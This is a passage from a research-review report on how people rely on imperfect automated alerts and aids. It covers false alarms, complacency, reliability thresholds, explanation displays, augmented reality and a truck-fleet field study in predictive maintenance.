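Other experiments show less clearly whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-analysed 12 experiments for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In one, pilots and students controlled simulated drones, and aids prone to either error did about equal harm when they were right 64% of the time. In another, certified air traffic controllers benefited moderately from an aid that caught every conflict but gave some false alarms, and hardly at all from one that gave no false alarms but missed a third of conflicts. The first aid was right 75% of the time and the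 second 67%, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that professionals can cope with false alarms when a miss would be serious.

Studies of drivers also disagree. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, published in March 2026, the first experiment used a warning system that sometimes missed hazards, and the second added false alarms. In the second, participants ignored the warnings whether overall reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with less reliable systems, while others found similar compliance across different false-alarm rates.

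These results mostly show people discounting alerts they have reason to doubt, although they are often cited as evidence of alert fatigue. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error to expect and averaged their results over the whole session, so the slow responses could reflect that warning rather than growing weariness. To show fatigue, an experiment would need to find that responses fall as false alarms accumulate, while the precision of the alerts stays the same.

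### Complacency when people are busy

The classic experiment on complacency concerned missed faults. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For half the participants, the number the software caught stayed constant at either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

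People whose software alternated between high and low reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap widened over time. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

Surprisingly, people whose software consistently missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose software consistently missed 2. Each of these subgroups had only six people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that a mediocre system won't necessarily keep its users alert, because they may get used to it as readily as to a good one.

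The effect depended on people having other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. Those who had only the gauges to watch were very efficient at catching the malfunctions the software missed, whether or not its performance varied. This fits the attention account and means that an analyst who also writes reports is at greater risk of missing such faults than one who only reads condition data. Setting aside time to check machines without alerts might therefore work better than telling busy analysts to be more careful.

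These participants faced at least two missed malfunctions every ten minutes, far more than any analyst faces. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to real work by giving each person only one failure to find. More people detected the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and when they had several tasks. People doing a single complex task detected it equally well in both periods. Monitoring can therefore lapse within half an hour, even with only one failure to find.

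People can also follow wrong advice even when they are actively considering it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid almost as often when its advice was wrong (68% of trials) as on ordinary trials (about 75%). Whether this was over-reliance depends on how easily they could have spotted the errors.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

According to a rule of thumb drawn from this research, an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time is worse than no aid. Zhang and colleagues repeated it in 2025. A manager who applied it to maintenance could scrap a useful system or approve a useless one.

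The rule comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, two of the researchers behind the joystick experiment. As Rein and colleagues explain, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. A few scored +2 or −2. They fitted a straight line to the scores against how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

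Scoring results by statistical significance discards information, because a large effect in a small experiment may score 0. Rein and colleagues therefore measured how far the aid moved average performance, in standard deviations. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found

effect of aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect was zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

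The evidence for any threshold of reliability below which an aid makes performance worse is weaker still, because it depends on only two of the 12 studies. No others found that an aid made performance worse, and these two came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' joystick experiment. In another study, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped people greatly with an artificial search task.

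Wiczorek and Meyer's results suggest why a single threshold is unlikely. Their poor aid was right 70% of the time and did harm, because the students were right about 81% of the time without it. The same aid might have helped people who were right only 60% of the time on their own. An aid's value depends on how its accuracy compares with the user's and on whether the user can tell when to follow it.

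The larger problem for maintenance is what "reliability" meant. In both reviews it was the share of all cases that the aid classified correctly:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

When faults are rare, nearly all cases are correct rejections, so they largely determine the figure. The pump system in the earlier example easily passes the 70% test, but so does a system that never gives an alert. A manager who took "reliability" to mean precision would reject the pump system because its precision is 14%, although its alerts are well worth acting on.

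Rein and colleagues had this problem with a real tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. They examined tests covering about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. At its best setting, the tool classified 96% of them correctly, but many of those pairs would never have worried a controller. When Rein and colleagues left out the pairs for which the tool had correctly given no warning, the figure fell to 19%. The tool was therefore far above or far below the threshold, depending on the calculation. Calculated the second way, the pump system's score is 8/60, or 13%.

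Replacing the rule with a minimum precision would not solve the problem, because Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between precision and benefit. In one search experiment, an aid with a precision of 23% helped people considerably, while the false-alarm-prone aid in the joystick experiment did serious harm with a precision of 56%.

Wickens and Dixon also included only experiments in which people could see all the raw data and the aid had no extra information, so "worse than no aid" meant worse than a person already watching the same gauge. In a plant with 1,000 pumps, nobody may be studying each pump's vibration data, so without the twin many early faults would go unnoticed. A fairer test is to compare the faults workers find and what they spend before and after the alerts are introduced.

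### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned the task. In Knocton and colleagues' study, accuracy without the aid rose from 70% in the first test to 84% in the second, so participants were still learning during the experiment. Professionals start from a higher level, and Rein and colleagues warn that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time could therefore make them perform worse.

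Experiments with industrial operators are rare and can be very small. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested software that advises power-grid operators on how to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. They used a realistic grid simulator and recorded heart rate, trust, completion time and the quality of the operator's actions, but they had only one pilot participant. One participant is enough to improve the software and the test, but not to estimate how operators in general would respond to bad advice.

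Faults are also far too common in the laboratory. Dixon and colleagues' students faced 40 failures in 40 minutes, whereas an operator with five pumps, each with a 1% chance of developing a fault in a given week, would wait about 20 weeks for one. The rarity of faults affects what operators can infer from silence as well as from alerts. In the joystick experiment, the miss-prone aid's silence was wrong on 32 of 72 trials, so it made sense to keep checking. If a system missed 8 of the 10 faults among 1,000 pumps and gave no false alarms, its silence would still be right for more than 99% of the pumps, and workers might take years to notice that it missed most faults.

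Frequent trials also speed up learning. In one experiment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, each participant classified 120 vessels with the help of an aid. A technician who checked one alert a week would need more than two years to check that many, and by then engineers might have re-fitted the twin several times.

Sessions lasted half an hour in the complacency experiments and about an hour in those of Wiczorek and Meyer and of Zhang and colleagues. Lapses of attention can appear in that time, but the loss of diagnostic skill that Bainbridge feared would take months or years, as would the alert fatigue that builds up over hundreds of fruitless inspections. Participants also had only seconds to answer and could not wait for another reading or ask a colleague who knew the machine.

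Finally, participants had little to lose from mistakes. Wiczorek and Meyer's students competed for lottery prizes of about $28, and Knocton and colleagues offered a bonus of ten Canadian dollars. Wiczorek and Meyer cite one study in which people took more advice from others when the decision was important, and another in which people did more of the work themselves as the risk rose. A technician deciding whether to stop a production line might therefore be more or less willing than a student to follow a doubtful alert.

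## Experiments on explanations, dashboards and augmented reality

A plant can change what workers see alongside its alerts even if it can't make the alerts more accurate soon. Designers can add the reasons for an alert, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, or a view of the machine with the suspect part marked. Most of the experiments below kept the predictions the same and changed only the display, so any difference in their results came from the display.

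None of these experiments used a live digital twin. Some of the aids were simplified models of real machines, others were scripts, and two of the most informative experiments were not about maintenance. The results on how people read a chart or use a stated probability should still apply to twins, which present their output in similar forms. But a twin can also show the reading it predicted, and these experiments did not test whether that helps.

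### Accepting or refusing a new maintenance date

In *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust*, Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) asked 39 engineering students to decide, as a planner would, whether to accept an algorithm's new date for a ship maintenance job or keep the old one. The display sometimes also showed how reliable the algorithm's analysis was, what might happen to the equipment and the ship's logistics, or both. The students knew that the algorithm was right about 90% of the time.

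In the preliminary results of *Trust in an autonomous agent for predictive maintenance*, participants accepted fewer proposals when they saw the risks, with or without the reliability. Simon and colleagues had predicted this, and also that showing only the reliability would increase acceptance. In the 2024 article, acceptance was notably lower when the display showed possible consequences and the situation was highly critical. Students who saw only the reliability trusted the algorithm more and perceived less risk than those who saw the risks.

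*Trust in an autonomous agent for predictive maintenance* concludes that showing risks does more to create appropriate trust than showing reliability. A fall in acceptance alone doesn't establish this, because if 90% of the agent's proposals are right, students who refuse more of them at random will make more mistakes.

Whether a refusal is a mistake also depends on the costs, so a planner who sees only that an algorithm is 90% reliable can't tell whether to accept its proposal. Suppose the algorithm proposes postponing a pump's service, which saves €500 if the algorithm is right but leads to a €20,000 breakdown if it is wrong. At 90% reliability, accepting saves an average of €450 but loses an average of €2,000 to breakdowns, so the planner should refuse. If the algorithm instead proposes bringing the service forward, accepting costs perhaps €500 and has a 90% chance of avoiding the breakdown,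 so the planner should accept.

Showing the risks may therefore have improved the students' decisions. To find out, the experimenters would have needed to score each decision by its consequences as well as count acceptances.

### What an explanation shows and leaves out

A planner might also want to know why the algorithm made a particular proposal. Feature importance, a common way to explain a single prediction, shows how much each reading contributed to it. For example, the bearing vibration and seal temperature had both risen in the coal plant's boiler feed pump. A simple model might estimate the probability of a fault from each reading, then take a weighted average. The numbers in this table are invented.

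| Reading | Probability of a fault, from this reading alone | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing vibration | 90% | 0.6 | 54 points |
| Seal temperature | 40% | 0.3 | 12 points |
| Flow | 10% | 0.1 | 1 point |

The contributions add up to 67%, above the 50% limit, so the model issues an alert. The explanation would be a bar chart with a long bar for vibration, a shorter one for seal temperature and a tiny one for flow. A technician would at least know where to start looking.

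A long bar in the chart means that a reading counted heavily in the calculation, not that the nearest part caused the fault. The chart would therefore not show that the fault was in the seal, as it was at the coal plant. It also leaves out whether the vibration sensor was accurate, whether an operator had just changed the load, how long the pump would last, and whether the weights were sensible. With equal weights, the same readings would average 47% and there would be no alert.

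Other explanations of the same alert would have different gaps. A rule might read "if vibration is above 35 micrometres and the seal is more than 5°C warmer than usual, then fault". A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result, such as "no alert if vibration had stayed at 34 micrometres". *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared these three styles for predictions about business processes, recording people's decisions before and after they saw the explanation. Both the style and how accurate people believed the system to be made a significant difference. A good result for bar charts may therefore not hold for rules, or for a system that people believe is less accurate.

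Different workers also need different explanations. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey of explanation methods, finds that the methods do not target a specific audience, although the readers could be developers, managers or mechanics. An analyst might use the weights to question the model, while a technician would probably rather know which part to check and how. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023), which draws on work with commercial vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, argues that the final maintenance decision should combine what the AI and the human expert know. The expert therefore needs to be able to see what the model has missed.

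Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. An aid suggested an answer each time and was right in 40 of 48 cases. In four of the eight cases it got wrong, it had used readings that the company's rules excluded. In the other four, it had given too much weight to a calculated reading so close to its threshold that noise could have pushed it across. A student who knew the rules could spot these mistakes in a chart of the weights the aid gave each reading.

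Each student worked through 12 cases with no explanation, 12 with the weights, 12 with if-then rules and 12 with both. The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, trust, workload or response time. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with the weights as with no explanation. An improvement of that size, for example from 80% to 86% correct, would be useful, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

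The experiment is weak evidence about what happens when the aid's advice is wrong. Each student saw only two of the aid's errors with each display, or 48 per display across the group, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The students also had the raw readings and a procedure for working out the answer by hand, so the explanations could do little more than save them effort. A technician without such a procedure might benefit more from an explanation, but would also find it harder to notice when the weights were wrong.

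### Explanations helped people accept good advice

A larger experiment found a clear benefit from transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended the better vehicle on 75% of missions. On the others, it left out one of the conditions or miscalculated its effect.

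For half the missions, students had a basic display that showed the importance the aid assigned to each criterion. For the other half, a detailed display added the aid's score for each vehicle and the conditions behind it. If the aid had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still visible on the map, so students could catch the error by comparing the two. A digital twin could similarly list the operator actions it has received as inputs, so that an analyst could see whether a change in pump speed was missing.

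The table gives the results for the 64 students who had no information about the aid's confidence. The overall figures can be calculated from the first two rows because 75% of the recommendations were good.

| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82% | 87% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

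The detailed display made the students faster and more accurate, but nearly all of the improvement came from accepting good advice. They became no better at rejecting bad advice, although the display contained the information they needed to do so. These students had been right 84% of the time in practice missions without the aid, so with the basic display, the aid saved them time but didn't make them more accurate.

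The improvement would probably be smaller for maintenance alerts, because the detailed display mainly helped students accept correct advice, and so many maintenance alerts are false. In the earlier pump example, only 14% of alerts were real. If the students accepted and rejected advice at the same rates at that precision, the detailed display would raise the share of correct decisions by less than 2 percentage points, compared with almost 5 in the experiment. Those rates would surely change, though, since people respond differently to an aid that is usually wrong.

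### Why confidence labels did not help

The other 67 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The students used the labels, but their decisions were no better overall than those of students who didn't see them.

When the aid was highly confident, students accepted 91% of its good advice and rejected 64% of its bad advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the good advice and rejected 74% of the bad. The confidence labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid, but not how well they could tell good advice from bad.

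A likely reason is that neither label justified rejecting the advice. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a student with no other information should have accepted it too. The labels would have been more useful for deciding when to work out the answer without the aid. These students had been right on 82% of practice missions. Assuming the missions were equally hard, they would have been right about 86% of the time if they had copied the aid when the label showed high confidence and done their own calculation otherwise, compared with the 83% they achieved with the basic display.

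A probability is more useful when it can change what a planner does. In the pump example, a 14% chance of a fault justified inspecting the pump but not stopping it, whereas a 60% chance would justify stopping it. A planner who sees only "medium" or "high" has to guess which action is appropriate.

Showing an aid's confidence can also make people too quick to dismiss its alerts. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots saw how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many of them said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Maintenance crews who did this would lose most of the benefit of the pump system, because nearly all of its alerts would carry a low probability.

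### When the explanation is wrong too

Explanations can also make people more likely to follow wrong output. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants for a post in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low.

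Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how the applicant's experience, education, final grade, English and office software skills had affected the estimate. When the estimate was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, the chart showed that one applicant's above-average final grade had strongly lowered the estimate. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to notice such contradictions and move further from the wrong estimate.

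Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates than those without charts. The charts made little difference when the estimate was accurate. Participants with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the others.

The finding about wrong estimates needs to be replicated, because it came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the effect they predicted did not appear. Still, they had noted in advance that explanations might convince people rather than inform them. They suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a competent system, or may feel they understand the output and stop checking it.

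Even with explanations, people still noticed some errors. Across both groups, participants' ratings differed from the wrong estimates by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15, though moving away from an accurate estimate made a rating worse. The "correct" answers were the average ratings of six graduate students, whereas a technician can usually open a pump and see whether the seal has failed.

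The same thing could happen with a drifting sensor. If the seal's temperature sensor started to read too high, the twin would calculate a large residual and issue an alert, and the explanation would list seal temperature as the main reason. All three would depend on the same bad reading, so their agreement would not be extra evidence of a fault. Measuring the seal's temperature with a hand-held thermometer would provide independent evidence.

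More explanation did not make the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment worse at rejecting bad advice. One difference is that the students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, while the people rating job applicants got no such feedback. Another is that the missing rain symbol was an error in the aid's inputs, which students could check against a map, whereas judging whether a final grade should count for or against an applicant takes more thought. This is a reason for a maintenance display to show the operators' log next to the readings, as the nuclear plants' prototype dashboard does, and not only a chart of weights.

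### A dashboard that its users liked

An explanation can please its users or raise their trust without improving their decisions. In the vehicle experiment, the detailed display raised usability ratings from about 58 to 61 out of 100 and trust from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5, and students also made more correct decisions. In the job applicant experiment, people with charts felt they understood more and reported about as much trust as the others, but they followed wrong estimates more closely. A company that only surveyed its users would have judged the explanations successful in both cases.

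Tests of maintenance dashboards often stop at such surveys. *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) describes a test of software for planning the maintenance of underground mining vehicles. The nine participants came from five Canadian mines. Most had worked in mining for more than 13 years, which is a strength of the test, but only one was a maintenance planner by job title.

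Each participant planned a week of maintenance for a fictional mine with 17 vehicles, once with predictions and once without. They had to choose three loaders to service, pick the four or five most important jobs for each, and place the work on a calendar. With predictions, the dashboard showed how many engine hours each vehicle had left before it needed servicing, along with a confidence score. It also suggested which vehicles to service, highlighted urgent jobs and could fill in the calendar. Participants could change any of the suggestions. The researchers had written the predictions in advance and made them all reliable.

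The nine participants rated the version without predictions at 2.0 and the version with them at 2.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Six preferred the version with predictions and generally found that it made decisions faster and simpler, while the other three saw too little difference to choose. Willingness to rely on the system averaged 4.8 out of 7.

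Seven of the nine participants followed the suggestions without questioning them. This was not over-reliance, since the suggestions were sound and nothing on the screen contradicted them. But the test could not have revealed over-reliance, because it included no bad suggestions. The researchers did not measure the quality of the schedules. They suspect that the high confidence scores, the complexity of the task and the lack of context made people more willing to accept the suggestions. Three participants wanted information on staff, costs or materials that was not shown, which a planner would normally use to challenge a proposed date.

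At the same time, participants tended to agree strongly that they wished they had a good way to monitor the system's decisions. If the screen gives people no easy way to check a suggestion, they may therefore accept it even when they would like to check it.

### Which prediction display did the experts prefer?

The nine experts also ranked four displays of the same prediction. The first showed only the remaining engine hours, and the second added a confidence score. The third added a sentence recommending what to do, and the fourth added a curve of the likely time to failure and a maintenance timeline. The researchers expected the third display to be the most popular, but six experts ranked the fourth highest.

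The curve is useful because it shows how uncertain the estimate is, which can change the planner's decision. Suppose a loader has an estimated 200 engine hours left and the next planned stop is in 150. If the estimate follows a bell curve, the chance of failure before the stop is about 16% with a standard deviation of 50 hours, but only about 0.6% with a standard deviation of 20. With the earlier costs of €500 for acting and €20,000 for a breakdown, the planner should act in the first case and wait in the second. A planner who saw only "200 hours left" couldn't distinguish the two cases, and adding a confidence score wouldn't be enough unless the planner knew what it measured.

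But a ranking does not show whether people can read the curve. Participants said they preferred it even if they did not fully understand it at first glance. Two found it hard to understand and therefore useless, and participants without a supervisory role preferred the recommendation in words. Asking each participant to estimate the chance that the loader would fail before the planned stop would have tested this better. A supervisor who likes the curve but misreads it could postpone the wrong job with more confidence than someone who saw only a number.

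Testing for over-reliance would be harder with only nine experts. If each received one bad suggestion, and three people caught it with one display and five with another, the difference could easily be chance. Mines could run the same exercise with many more planners during training, include a few suggestions that conflict with the vehicle's records, and score the schedules afterwards.

### Putting the twin's data on the machine

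With a dashboard, the technician has to find the part named on the screen. Augmented reality can mark the part itself. A tablet adds text, arrows or diagrams to the picture from its camera, while a headset shows them in front of the wearer's eyes.

The augmented-reality device first works out its position relative to the machine, for example by recognising a printed marker or the shape of the casing. If the digital twin includes a three-dimensional model, that model contains the location of each sensor and part. The software converts a sensor's location into a point on the display and draws the reading there, repeating the calculation as the technician moves.

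A small error in the device's position or orientation can put a label in the wrong place. If the device misjudges its orientation by 1° and the part is 2 metres away, the label is off by

2 m × tan(1°) ≈ 3.5 cm

This hardly matters for a label on a gearbox, but it could make an arrow point to the wrong bolt or valve. A correctly placed label can also show the wrong data, for instance if a technician swapped two sensor cables during a repair and nobody updated the twin. Even a correctly placed, up-to-date overlay would have pointed to the coal plant pump's bearing when the fault was in its seal.

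Trials of augmented reality have mostly tested how well people follow instructions. An early paper, *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2002), compared overlaid three-dimensional instructions with other media. The overlay cut the error rate by 82%, with the largest reduction in cumulative errors. Ratings of mental effort suggested that it also reduced the mental work the task required.

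This result is encouraging for repairs, where a misplaced part can cause the next failure. But the participants were following correct instructions, and an overlay that people follow more closely could do more damage when it is wrong. The trial also had no alerts for people to question, and an overlay that helps a technician replace a bearing correctly does not show whether the bearing needed replacing.

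Later trials have included more realistic work, such as repairing an industrial robot's switch cabinet, and have recruited professional naval maintenance workers. The form of the instructions matters as well as the device. In one maintenance task, three-dimensional animations cut completion time by 14% compared with video, although users worried about misguidance and over-reliance. If the crew in the pump example spent half an hour on each of its 58 weekly inspections, a 14% saving would free about four hours.

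### Wrong overlays and unseen hazards

Few experiments have tested maintenance overlays that were wrong or misplaced. The most relevant evidence comes from a visual search experiment, in which augmented-reality cues helped people find a target. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. Cues that showed the target's location, with an arrow or a small map, helped more than a cue that showed what the target looked like. But when the cues were wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective one without examining the images carefully.

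Maintenance overlays mostly show location too. An arrow to a bearing saves the technician from searching, but a technician who searches the pump for the source of a vibration might also notice a leaking seal. However, a technician has more ways to catch an error than someone looking at images. If the arrow is wrong, the bearing may be cool to the touch and turn smoothly, and the technician usually has time to check.

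Even less is known about whether overlays distract technicians from hazards. Attention narrowing means concentrating on one part of a scene and missing what happens elsewhere. An overlay could cause it by drawing the eye to a bright label or by covering part of the view. It could also reduce the problem by letting a technician watch the machine instead of repeatedly looking down at a manual. The software could also mark known hazards, such as hot surfaces. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the design.

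The usual measures of time and errors would not settle this, because a technician who walks past a loose guard without seeing it may finish sooner than one who stops to fix it. In a better trial, researchers would place a harmless mock hazard near the work area, leave it out of the instructions, and compare how many technicians notice it when using a headset, a tablet or a paper manual.

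## Truck technicians before and after an alert system

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied truck technicians who worked with alerts for well over a year and whose mistakes were expensive. The technicians worked for an American company that makes consumer goods and delivers them in its own trucks. In March 2020 the company bought software that warns technicians when part of an engine is likely to fail. Harris and Yellen compared engine repairs on about 700 heavy trucks before and after the purchase.

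The alerts came from a trained model, not a digital twin. The model used only sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see, so it made that information easier to interpret but added nothing new about the truck. A twin's residuals might add new information. The findings on how technicians weighed an alert against the cost of a repair should therefore apply to twins better than the exact savings do.

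The technicians needed help interpreting the trucks' data. A truck typically produced about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes a day. A fault code is a message that the truck's onboard computer generates when a reading breaks a factory-set rule, for example when the air entering the turbocharger is too hot. A typical technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks, which meant about 300 to 600 codes a day. Technicians told the researchers that an extremely high share of these codes were false, so responding to all of them would have been a mistake even if there had been time.

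The new software gave far fewer alerts, each about a particular problem such as overheating or a coolant leak. The fleet's managers, not the model, labelled each type of alert "high severity" or "medium severity". The software did not recommend repairs or account for their cost.

Harris and Yellen compared September 2019 to March 2020, just before the alerts began, with March 2021 to November 2022, when the technicians had had the alerts for at least a year. The cleaned data cover 4,406 truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week) in the first period and 16,925 in the second. Scheduled servicing does not count as a repair in these data because technicians had no choice about it.

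### How often the alerts were right

In the second period, a high-severity alert preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the truck-weeks without a breakdown. Trucks broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks. Harris and Yellen do not report the precision of the alerts, but Bayes' rule gives it from their figures:

precision = (0.214 × 0.015) / (0.214 × 0.015 + 0.023 × 0.985) ≈ 12%

In 1,000 truck-weeks, technicians would therefore get about 26 high-severity alerts, of which 3 would precede a breakdown. Another 12 breakdowns would occur without a high-severity alert. Breakdowns were slightly more common in the second period, and using that period's rate raises precision to 14%.

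That precision happens to match the imaginary pump system's, but the truck software's *d′* is only about 1.2, less than half the pump system's. The software reaches a similar precision only by giving few alerts and missing nearly four in five breakdowns.

The true precision is probably higher than 12%, because a repair can prevent the breakdown that would have confirmed the alert. Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after 36.6% of high-severity alerts. If those repairs prevented every breakdown among the repaired trucks, and technicians chose which flagged trucks to repair at random, about 19% of flagged trucks (12%/0.634) would have broken down without a repair. If technicians chose the trucks in the worst condition, the figure would be higher. Any plant that acts on its alerts will have the same difficulty counting false alarms.

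Harris and Yellen trained their own model on the same data to see how much better the alerts could have been. At the same false-alarm rate, their model caught only slightly more breakdowns than the high-severity alerts. The medium-severity alerts were better than chance but fell well short of what the data allowed.

### How technicians responded

Counting the repairs that follow alerts would exaggerate the software's effect, because technicians would have spotted some of those problems anyway. Harris and Yellen needed to know what technicians used to do when a truck showed the same signs but no alert came. They trained a second model that reproduced the software's alerts almost perfectly from the sensor readings and fault codes. They then ran it on the data from before March 2020 to identify the weeks in which each truck would have had an alert.

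In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before. Once the alerts were real, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of the alerts themselves. This is large, since technicians repaired a truck in only 10.5% of all truck-weeks.

The same comparison gives an effect of about 5 points for medium-severity alerts. Technicians responded less to the less informative alerts, which is roughly what Lee and See meant by trust with good resolution. But they may only have been following the labels, since the managers had told them which alerts were serious.

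Still, nearly two-thirds of high-severity alerts did not lead to a repair that week. The 36.6% repair rate is too high for probability matching, which would have had technicians repair about 12% of flagged trucks, in line with the alerts' precision. How many alerts technicians ignored is unknown, because the data show only repairs, and a technician who inspected the engine and left it alone looks the same as one who never read the alert.

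The fleet's overall results hardly changed. The weekly repair rate fell from 10.8% to 10.5% and the weekly breakdown rate rose from 1.4% to 1.7%, but both changes could be due to chance. A manager who judged the software by these figures would have concluded that it was useless or slightly harmful.

But the pandemic began between the two periods. The recorded cost of labour and parts for a repair rose by $128, or about a fifth, workshops had about 12% more open work orders per truck, and some parts became hard to get. When repairs become more expensive, a sensible technician does fewer of them and accepts more breakdowns, which could hide any benefit of the alerts.

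### Separating beliefs from costs

To find out whether it did, Harris and Yellen built a mathematical model of the technician's decision. The model is based on the cost rule from the pump example. Technicians repair a truck if their estimate of the breakdown risk exceeds the cost of the repair divided by the cost of a breakdown.

A decision not to repair is hard to interpret. The technician may think the truck is healthy, or may think it is at risk of failing but that a repair is too expensive this week. The records contain neither the technician's belief nor the full cost of a repair, which includes taking the truck off the road and using workshop space.

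The solution is to find things that affect only one side of the rule. The example below uses invented repair rates.

| | Quiet workshop | Busy workshop |
|---|---|---|
| No fault code | 10% | 6% |
| Fault code | 27% | 18% |

The fall from 10% to 6% when the workshop is busy must reflect cost, because a busy workshop does not make an engine more likely to fail. The rise from 10% to 27% when there is a fault code reflects the risk technicians believe the code indicates, since it has no effect on how busy the workshop is. A code could also point to a repair that needs expensive parts, so the researchers used the company's accounts to adjust for that. If the code has little to do with breakdowns, the 17-point rise means that technicians take it too seriously.

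Harris and Yellen did this with 20 measures of each truck's condition and history, chosen from more than 2,000. They also accounted for how a repair this week makes the truck less likely to need one next week.

Repair decisions alone show which trucks a technician considers riskier, but not the percentage risk the technician assigns to each. To estimate those percentages, the researchers assumed that technicians were right about the average risk across all trucks and that they saw some trucks as having no risk. They then estimated beliefs and costs separately for each period and compared the beliefs with actual breakdowns.

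The researchers scored the technicians' estimated beliefs by AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a technician's estimated belief ranks a random truck-week that ended in a breakdown as riskier than a random one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect foresight gives 1.

| Whose estimate of risk | AUC |
|---|---|
| Technicians before the alerts | 0.598 |
| Technicians with the alerts | 0.704 |
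| The researchers' own model | 0.779 |

Before the alerts, technicians were only somewhat better than chance at telling which of two trucks would break down. With the alerts, they closed about 59% of the gap to the researchers' model. This result is more robust than the others because it depends only on how technicians ranked the trucks, not on the two assumptions about percentages.

The technicians' estimates also tracked the actual odds of a breakdown more closely. Before the alerts, technicians overreacted to weak signs, and when their estimate of the odds doubled, the actual odds rose by only about 18%. With the alerts, the actual odds rose by about 76%.

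### The value of doing fewer repairs

Harris and Yellen then simulated decisions using the earlier beliefs, the later beliefs, and the risk estimates from their own model, with 500,000 truck-years for each. They kept repair costs at their pre-pandemic level so that only the quality of the predictions differed.

The technicians' later beliefs saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 if it costs $10,000. For 700 trucks, that is $168,000 to $336,000 a year, before paying for the software. Using the researchers' risk estimates would have saved another $43 per truck at the lower breakdown cost, so the technicians achieved about 85% of the possible savings.

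All of the gain came from doing fewer repairs. Spending on repairs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while the cost of breakdowns rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, that increase equals about eight extra breakdowns a year across 700 trucks. The company had bought the software to help technicians spot trucks at risk of breaking down, but its main benefit was apparently to reduce unnecessary repairs.

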